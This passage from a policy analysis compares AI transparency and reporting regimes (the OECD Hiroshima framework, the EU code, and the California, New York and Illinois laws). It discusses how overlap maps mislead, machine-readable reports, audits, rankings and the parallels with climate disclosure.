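| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Law | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California | Same, plus registration every two years | Same as California | None required | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
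| Illinois, SB 315 (mostly from 2028) | Law | Same as California | Same, plus compliance | Same, with audit report to the state | Same, plus yearly registration and audit | Same, plus redacted audit report | Independent auditor | Same as New York |
| EU and state incident notices | Law, with EU deadlines in the code | Developers | One event | AI Office or state | Within 24 hours to 15 days of discovery | Mostly confidential | Authority can follow up | Fines |
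| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | Voluntary | Organisations seeking a certificate | Management system | Certifier | Usually a three-year certificate with yearly audits | Usually only the certificate | Accredited certifier | No certificate |
| 2023 White House commitments | Voluntary | 16 companies | Powerful new models | Public | With major releases | Public report | None | None |
| Seoul commitments | Voluntary | 20 companies | Severe risks | Public; trusted actors for sensitive details | No fixed schedule | Safety framework | None required | None |
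| White House accord | Voluntary | Six companies | Controls on models | Board committee | No full schedule | Planned controls only | Independent auditor or evaluator | None stated |

Full publicity and outside checking seldom go together in the table. Illinois comes closest to combining the two.

### One test traced through the table

The developer in the earlier example tests whether a new model can find and exploit software flaws without human help. Almost every mechanism in the table covers this kind of test in some way, but they set different expectations for developers.

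The 2023 White House commitments call for companies to publish the results of adversarial testing, and evaluations of dangerous capabilities where they can responsibly disclose them. In Seoul, companies promised to compare such results with a threshold for intolerable risk. California requires a summary of the results, signatories to the EU code give the AI Office the details, and the OECD does not require any results.

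The next table sorts the relations between these documents into the five kinds described at the beginning: citation, reuse of evidence, equivalence, a voluntary practice that becomes a duty, and shared subjects with no link.

| From | To | What connects them on testing | Kind of relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Hiroshima report | The OECD lists the code as a tick box, and the developer can describe the same tests | Citation and reuse |
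| Seoul safety framework | Hiroshima report | The same thresholds can answer the OECD's question about severe risks | Reuse |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Hiroshima report | The OECD has a tick box for ISO standards, but a certificate says little about one test | Citation |
| System card | California transparency report | The state accepts the card if it contains the required information | Reuse |
| Companies' safety frameworks | California law | Legislators made publication compulsory | Practice becomes a duty |
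| EU code | Article 55 of the AI Act | Following the code helps to demonstrate compliance, but is not conclusive | Close to equivalence |
| Federal rule | Illinois law | A designated rule could replace the state's requirements, but none exists yet | Equivalence, unused |
| White House accord | Hiroshima report | Both concern safeguards against dangerous capabilities | Shared subject, no link |

Every link involving a Hiroshima report either leads to the report or has no legal effect, so it makes sense to write the report last.

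The EU code's link to Article 55 doesn't fit neatly into any of the five kinds. The Commission's approval of the code makes the link stronger than reuse, but calling it "equivalence" without qualification would overstate it. A good map needs room for a sentence of explanation beside the label.

Tagging alone would make the overlap look much larger. Bommasani and colleagues found that five of the six policies they examined required some evaluation of the potential for intentional harm, such as misuse by criminals, but none required that outsiders be able to reproduce it. A developer could therefore earn the same tag under five of the policies with a test that nobody else could repeat.

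### How maps mislead

The same term can refer to different requirements, and overlooking this is the easiest mistake to make when mapping overlaps. In California, a "transparency report" is a document about one new model. Anthropic used the same words in the title of its first Hiroshima report, which is mostly about company-wide practices. Bommasani and colleagues explain that on social media, a transparency report is a recurring set of statistics on matters such as government requests to remove posts. A search for the phrase would match all three, but a company could not submit one in place of another.

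Another mistake is to read a one-way match as if it worked in both directions. CeSIA's figures on the OECD's website are easy to misread this way because they count matches only from the Hiroshima side. The same is true of a crosswalk by the Geneva AI Governance Institute, or GAIGI (2026), which maps 36 subcategories of NIST's framework to six other frameworks, including Chinese and Singaporean ones. It would leave out any EU duty with no counterpart among the 36. GAIGI warns that the mapping does not imply legal equivalence.

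This problem affects an attractive suggestion from the April 2026 discussion, that mapping a national framework to NIST's framework, the Hiroshima code and ISO/IEC 42001 would show companies that complying with one largely satisfies the others. That might be true for a few common practices, such as naming the person responsible for AI risk. For a whole framework, someone would have to check whether complying with each one satisfies the others, and the result would probably be less encouraging. One participant preferred to use "compatibility" for laws, meaning that different rules can coexist, and to keep "interoperability" for systems that exchange and use information.

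Counting items of unequal weight produces precise but misleading percentages. In the study of 100 indicators, disclosing a model's licence counts as much as evaluating whether criminals could misuse the model. Suppose a company finds that nine of a new law's ten requirements match work it has already done. If each of the nine would have taken ten minutes and the tenth takes six weeks, the 90% overlap saves the company only an hour and a half of work. A map could avoid this by estimating the work that remains for each item, or at least by reporting safety tests separately from basic facts about the model.

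Maps also go out of date quickly. Bommasani and colleagues listed the 2023 US executive order as in effect, which was correct in February 2024. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, as Faveri, Shank and colleagues note in *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2025). Their report, which they stopped updating in October 2025, describes Colorado's AI law as the first comprehensive one for the private sector, but Colorado repealed and replaced that law in 2026, according to Dhiman.

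A regulation of 8 July 2026 also amended the EU AI Act, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks up the changes. Dhiman reports that the package postpones the duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring to December 2027, and for AI in regulated products to August 2028. GAIGI's crosswalk dates from February 2026, so anyone using it should check its EU entries against the amended text.

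A map's terms can become outdated. *An Open Knowledge Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Concepts and Requirements* (2024) lists "user" and "small scale provider" among the actors defined in the AI Act. The Act as adopted uses "deployer" instead of "user", so a company searching that map for its duties as a deployer might find nothing.

Dhiman observes that the AI Act's requirements have stayed much the same in kind, but their dates have moved. A map should therefore store each requirement, its legal status and its starting date separately. Then, if legislators postpone a requirement, whoever maintains the map can change the date without redoing the match.

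### Who could keep a shared map current

Participants in the April discussion repeatedly asked for maps that someone keeps up to date, because the rules can shift in a single week. The OECD is the most obvious candidate to maintain them. Its Policy Navigator covers policies in more than 80 countries, its Catalogue of Tools and Metrics lists standards and tests, and it already publishes the Hiroshima reports. Tanner and colleagues report a proposal to connect these resources and align them with the layers in the draft report. Some participants mentioned the work of an OECD expert group on AI risk and accountability.

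The OECD has a stake in the result, however, because a map that shows a lot of overlap makes its questionnaire look more useful. It also has no authority to interpret EU or California law. It could reduce both problems by asking each regulator to check the entries about its own rules, and by publishing who checked each entry and when. Regulators might hesitate, since companies could treat a confirmed entry as legal advice. The regulators could confirm only that an entry cites the right provision and describes its legal status correctly, which would have caught the kinds of errors Fabiano found.

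MIT's *AI Governance Map* already covers a larger collection, using language models to classify more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents from CSET's AGORA archive. An update described in MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) sorts them by risk, type of actor, industry, stage of development and legislative status, among other categories. These categories are useful for finding documents that discuss cyberattacks, for example, but alone they don't show a company whether meeting one document's requirements has any effect under another.

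The United Nations has put the interoperability and compatibility of AI governance approaches up for discussion among governments and other participants. A map made through the UN could include China more easily than one made through the Hiroshima process, but participants would probably take longer to agree on how it describes laws. The UN could instead use its meetings to find errors and missing countries in a map that the OECD or researchers maintain.

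### What machine-readable reports would add

A map can show a customer that question 12 in one scheme corresponds to paragraph 4 in another, but someone still has to find and read the answers. If companies published their reports as structured data, software could retrieve both answers and flag differences.

Most existing rules provide little help with mapping the overlaps. *Policy Cards* (2025) points out that NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act define what information must exist, but not how to represent it so that software can check it. *PASTA* (2026) finds that existing formats for documenting AI tend to serve one set of rules, describe only technical behaviour or focus on human readers. It describes a need for an accessible document that helps people assess a system under several policies.

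Reports by social media platforms show how standard data can reveal gaps in a company's practices. In the first round of reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, 19 large platforms published figures on their content moderators. Bommasani and colleagues note that X had more than 2,000 moderators whose primary language was English, but at most two for each of several other languages, including Italian and Polish. A general statement that X moderates content in many languages would not have revealed this.

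AI companies could do something similar for the hacking test. Each record might contain the model's name and version, the date, the test, the result, the safeguards in place and the relevant legal provisions. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) proposes a system like this for the EU AI Act, with 43 pass-or-fail criteria and a store of evidence indexed by article. If lawmakers renumbered an article, a company could update the index without rewriting the evidence.

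The record would also need to describe the test method. When Google compared its Gemini model with GPT-4 on a common knowledge test, it gave Gemini 32 worked examples and had it reason step by step, while GPT-4 received five examples and standard instructions. Bommasani and colleagues use this case to show why a score alone can mislead. A database that stored only the two scores would let readers rank the models without showing them that the test conditions differed.

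Some subjects are harder to record as a database field. *Governance-as-Code* acknowledges that software can't directly check generated text for bias in tone or framing, so developers first have to choose measurable substitutes. A biased model would pass a check based on a poor substitute. Companies can also make false statements in a structured file, although inconsistencies with their other filings would be easier to spot.

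The OECD could begin with modest changes to Hiroshima reports. Software can already compare the tick-box answers in version 2.0, and giving each question a permanent number would keep the comparisons working after the next revision. Companies could also mark information as "not disclosed" and give a reason, as Bommasani and colleagues recommend, so readers would not have to guess what a blank means. Illinois will require machine-readable summaries in developers' model reports. If the OECD used the same field names where the subjects match, developers that file both reports could fill in those fields once.

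## Whether a clearer role would improve coordination

A shared map could show which documents overlap, but the OECD and the G7 would still have to decide what Hiroshima reports are for. In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues argued that companies and governments would coordinate better if the Hiroshima framework had a clearer place among other AI rules. They expected this to clarify concepts, show how processes are linked and help people "identify opportunities to build on existing work".

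For example, the OECD could state that a Hiroshima report summarizes how a company manages AI risks as of a given date, and that test results for a particular model belong in that model's system card. A hospital comparing two suppliers would then know which document to open, and neither supplier would have to guess how much to write about individual models.

Bogen and colleagues say only that a clearer role "could" improve coordination. They based this on their survey, interviews and the first 24 reports, but did not test it.

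### From awareness to better practice

A clearer role can improve how companies manage AI only if people know about the framework, organisations file reports, the reports are useful and somebody acts on them. The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

Confusion about the framework's purpose seems to limit awareness. Bogen and colleagues found that some specialised firms saw it mainly as a forum for developers of large general-purpose models. In *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (2025), Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi's Tokyo study of 11 participating companies, several interviewees said that even their own colleagues did not understand why the reports mattered. A plain statement of who should report and why would help.

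It is less clear that such a statement would lead more organisations to report. Meta and Mistral AI helped to shape the framework, so they presumably understood its purpose, yet neither had filed a report by the end of November 2026. More organisations reported in 2026 than in 2025, but the OECD had changed the questionnaire and France had promoted it, so the increase can't be credited to a clearer role.

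The case for a clearer role is stronger when it comes to the content of reports. Interviewees were unsure how much detail to give, and those who sell to other businesses had documents for their clients but little experience of explaining the same things to the public. Clearer instructions would help them, but would help the largest developers less, as these had the staff to answer in detail and often stayed vague anyway.

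There is little evidence about how readers use the reports. Some of the business suppliers told Ema and colleagues that their reports help clients assess suppliers and make purchasing decisions, but neither study identifies a buyer that chose a supplier because of a report. Governments have made some use of the reports. For instance, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications drew on the first ones for its guide for new participants.

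The best-supported benefit of reporting occurs inside companies. Interviewees repeatedly said that preparing a report made departments work together and reconsider how they governed AI, although they were judging their own work. A company could get much of this benefit by completing the questionnaire without publishing the answers.

### Five possible roles and their conflicts

Supporters of the framework have at least five roles in mind, and each calls for a different kind of report.

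| Role | Main readers | What a useful report would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Learning between companies | Risk staff at other companies | Detailed methods, including what failed |
| Public index | Researchers and regulators | Short answers with dated links to fuller documents |
| First step for small firms | The firm's own staff | Basic answers about risks and responsibilities |
| Source for buyers | Purchasing officers | Comparable facts about a named product, with signs of outside checks |
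| Test bed for law | Legislators and regulators | Answers to new questions, showing what companies can realistically disclose |

Futurium presents the reports as a way for companies to learn from each other and as a benchmark for an organisation's own policies. Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi's *HAIP Handbook* (2025) uses the framework as a practical guide for organisations starting to govern AI, and includes a worksheet. Habuka and Socol de la Osa see the Hiroshima code as a basis for national rules and propose incorporating its principles into national standards. Anthropic's first report already works as an index because it consists mostly of references to other pages.

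The most obvious conflict is between wide participation and detailed comparison. The hospital would like error rates for each product, measured the same way for every supplier. A five-person firm that builds on a rented model may not have these figures, and might not report at all if the OECD required them. If the figures were optional, suppliers with poor results could leave them out.

Using reports to share lessons between companies conflicts with using them to win customers. Risk staff at a rival company would benefit from reading about a safeguard that failed, but a company has little reason to describe the failure in a document that customers use to compare it with its rivals.

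Using the framework to test new questions, as the OECD did with AI agents, would help legislators but make it harder for researchers to track a company's progress, because they need the same questions every year. Companies may also answer more cautiously if they expect their answers to become legal requirements. But Ema and colleagues found that some companies report partly because they hope to influence regulation.

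Other roles are compatible with one another. An index could also help buyers, since a purchasing officer could read a two-sentence answer and follow a link for the details. Small firms taking a first step could learn from other companies' answers.

The OECD therefore doesn't need to choose one role for every participant. Large developers could file an index with short, complete answers, and small firms could use the questionnaire mainly to organise their own work. But buyers would have to know which kind of report they were reading, or they might take a small firm's brief answers as a sign of poor practice.

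### What happened to the recommendations

Bogen and colleagues made detailed proposals for the next version of the framework in a paper published by the Brookings Institution. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one of the paper's authors has since joined Amazon's cloud business. But the proposals don't look like favours to these companies, because several would make the companies' reports easier to compare or check.

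The OECD launched version 2.0 four months later. It had already received similar feedback from companies and ran its own pilot, so even where the new version matches a proposal, the paper may not have caused the change.

| Proposal | In version 2.0? |
|---|---|
| A mix of structured and open questions | Yes |
| Guidance on which questions suit which organisations | Yes, by role but not by size |
| A stable core with modules that the OECD can update | Partly: the seven themes remain, but no questions are marked as permanent |
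| A separate, shorter framework for organisations with limited capacity | No: everyone uses the same questionnaire |
| A statement of the report's intended audience | No field for it |
| Marks showing which parts an auditor has checked | No field for them |
| Updates after major changes or incidents | No: reports are still annual |
| Credit for good reports in procurement | Left to governments and other buyers |

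The paper also lists details that a good answer on risk might include. The OECD now asks about two of them, board oversight and decision-making authority. It does not ask whether safety teams are independent of product teams and commercial pressure, which would be more revealing at a company racing to release a model.

Another proposal would let readers filter reports by type of organisation, size or topic. The OECD lets readers browse by keyword, country and reporting period. Respondents now state their role and can add their size, so the OECD could offer filters for both without asking companies for more information.

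### Which proposals would help most

A stable core of a few basic questions would let readers compare all organisations, while modules would cover subjects such as agents or model training. Saeri and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for large companies' reports on AI risks. Every large company would report on a few common risks, such as cyberattacks that use AI. Banks would add fraud because their industry is vulnerable to it, and those that deploy AI would add risks from several agents interacting.

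A core set of questions with additional modules would work better than asking every organisation the same 31 questions. But organisations might skip the modules, so the OECD would have to make at least one mandatory for each role.

The easiest proposal to carry out is for companies to state their report's audience. Ema and colleagues recommend doing this at the start of the report, because rewriting the questionnaire for each audience would make it less flexible and coherent. Companies can already name their audience in an optional comment field. Bogen and colleagues would go further and encourage plain summaries for general readers, with technical details for experts. The hospital's managers could read the summary, and its engineers could read the technical details.

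Marking the audited parts of a report would do more for trust. Bogen and colleagues want readers to know who carried out a review, when, and what it found. On staff training, for example, a company might usefully report that a named firm checked the records of everyone hired in 2025 and found two people who had missed the course. The OECD offers tick boxes for working with independent auditors and for outside red teaming, but these do not show which answers in the report anyone has checked.

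Ema and colleagues suggest handling audits separately from Hiroshima reporting. Reports could still use audits done for other purposes if companies marked the answers that each audit covered. The auditors that six companies promised to hire under the White House accord could provide some of this evidence. But an "audited" label that didn't state the audit's scope would be worse than no label if the auditor had looked at only one product.

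Procurement could be the strongest incentive. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large companies that buy AI should give credit for meaningful reports. If a ministry gave points for any report, however thin, suppliers would file the shortest one the OECD would publish. The ministry could instead require the supplier to confirm in the contract that specific answers apply to the product on offer. A false answer could then be a breach of contract.

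Such a preference would be unfair to companies in countries whose organisations cannot file. A ministry could avoid this by accepting the same answers in another form.

Investors could also push companies to report. One interviewee told Ema and colleagues that companies would have a strong reason to do so if shareholders and institutional investors came to value the framework. An October 2026 post on the OECD's AI policy website, *Investors matter for the future of trustworthy AI. Are they ready?*, says investors are only beginning to treat trustworthy AI as something that affects business performance.

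Reusing evidence filed elsewhere is the most practical way to save companies work, but a link alone is not enough, and Bogen and colleagues recommend pasting the relevant text into the answer. Reuse saves less work for companies that operate in languages other than English. One speaker at a November 2025 event said that having to report in English was a considerable burden on Japanese companies, according to a summary by the University of Tokyo (2026).

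Updates after major events would fix a different problem, the wait for the next annual report. Bogen and colleagues suggest them for large jumps in capability, new uses of a system and serious incidents. Under such a rule, Anthropic might have updated its report soon after disclosing in October that its models had acted on real websites.

### Why companies object to rankings

At the Tokyo meeting in June 2025, Ema and colleagues presented possible criteria for evaluating reports, along with a sample ranking. Some participants objected strongly. According to slides from the University of Tokyo (2025), many companies oppose scores or rankings that ignore differences between business models. The researchers themselves warn of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people aim for it.

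The objection is convincing for simple totals. Version 2.0 has 15 tick boxes for measures that protect AI systems during testing. Ranking companies by number of ticks would put one with 12 weak measures above one with six strong ones. It would also penalise a firm that leaves boxes empty because its supplier does the testing.

But companies also have an interest in avoiding unfavourable comparisons, and a ban on rankings would not stop outsiders from ranking them. The Future of Life Institute already gives companies credit for filing a Hiroshima report, though it does not grade the answers. If the OECD helped readers compare similar organisations on particular questions, readers would have less need for a crude overall score. For example, a bank could look up how other banks approve an AI agent's payments without anyone ranking the banks.

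Ema and colleagues are more lenient and want people to treat a report as "credit for transparency efforts". Some participants thought filing one deserved praise in itself. This approach may encourage companies new to reporting, but it is too generous to a large developer that files ten pages of links.

### The comparison with climate reporting

Supporters of voluntary AI reporting can cite climate reporting as a precedent. Voluntary climate reports were inconsistent, which led an international task force to publish a common format in 2017 and then led to mandatory reporting. Saeri and colleagues say AI reporting is at the start of the same process and describe the Hiroshima framework as an early attempt at standardisation.

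UK listed companies cut their emissions by 8% relative to European peers after reporting became compulsory, according to Downar and colleagues (2021), whom Saeri and colleagues cite. If the peers' emissions fell from 100 to 95, for example, the UK companies' emissions would have fallen from 100 to about 87. Comparing the two groups helps separate the effect of the rule from trends that affected all of Europe, such as cheaper renewable energy.

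This is good evidence that disclosure can change what companies do, but it concerns compulsory disclosure. It also doesn't show that the whole path from voluntary reports to a mandate is necessary. The UK introduced its rule in 2013, four years before the task force made its recommendations.

The UK did have a standard way to measure the problem, which AI regulators lack. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, companies count their direct emissions separately from the indirect emissions of what they buy and sell, and convert them all into one unit. AI risks have no equivalent unit. A chatbot's rate of wrong medical answers can't be added to a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon, so a company could not report that its total AI risk fell by 8%.

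Emissions also happen every year, so companies can measure and report the previous year's. But some of the worst AI risks have never materialised. A developer could report ten years without a catastrophe because its safeguards were excellent or because it had been lucky.

AI reporting also differs from emissions reporting because a full account of a model's security flaws could help a criminal, whereas a factory can publish its emissions without helping anyone attack it. Saeri and colleagues answer that a company can publicly acknowledge a risk without describing its defences. US public companies, for example, must publicly describe how they manage cybersecurity risks.

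AI reporting has also developed in a different order from climate reporting. The EU and California imposed duties on developers of the most powerful models before companies had agreed on a common public format, and California built on companies' own safety frameworks rather than on Hiroshima reports. The climate comparison is more useful for the banks, hospitals and retailers that use AI, because most of them fall outside these laws. They could report separately on the AI they build and the AI they buy, much as climate reports separate direct from indirect emissions.

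Even then, a common format would not guarantee better behaviour. Saeri and colleagues cite research that found companies using environmental and social reporting strategically instead of changing their practices.

### Is enforcement the real problem?

A sceptic would say that clarifying the framework's role would barely matter because its main weakness is the lack of checks and penalties. Saeri and colleagues call the framework "voluntary, self-attested and unverified". Habuka and Socol de la Osa, who support the Hiroshima process, acknowledge that there is no guarantee anyone will follow non-binding guidelines.

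Bogen and colleagues concede that people may come to see the reports as a public relations exercise unless they can learn how companies carry out what the reports describe.

Even a perfect explanation of the framework's role from the OECD would not make a company that falsely claimed to test every model more likely to get caught, and Meta could still decline to report. Neither problem comes from confusion about the framework's place among other rules.

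If the OECD hired auditors but left the questions and their purpose vague, the auditors might confirm that a company has a privacy policy and a committee on AI ethics, but a hospital would still not know whether the product it wants to buy leaks patient data. Auditors need specific claims to check, and companies are more likely to make specific claims if they know who will read them and why.

Full verification would also be expensive. Auditing the 35 reports filed under version 2.0 would mean examining dozens of organisations with very different products. Many small organisations would probably stop taking part if they had to pay, and if the OECD paid instead, governments would be funding checks on tiny consultancies while regulators struggle to supervise the most powerful models. A better arrangement would let small firms report unaudited, require large developers to show which parts of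 their reports an outsider has checked, and leave penalties to governments that can enforce them.

The sceptic is therefore right about accountability, because a clearer role won't make a dishonest company honest or a reluctant one take part. But Bogen and colleagues made a narrower claim about coordination, where confusion over terms, audiences and documents does waste effort. The evidence supports a modest benefit to coordination, mostly for organisations that already want to report well.

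The OECD could test how much a clearer role would help. Version 2.0 changed the questions, the roles and the format at once, so a comparison with the first round can't isolate the effect of any one change. Before the next revision, the OECD could give half of the new participants a one-page explanation of the report's purpose and audience, and give the other half only the current instructions. It could then ask purchasing officers which group's reports answered more of their questions.
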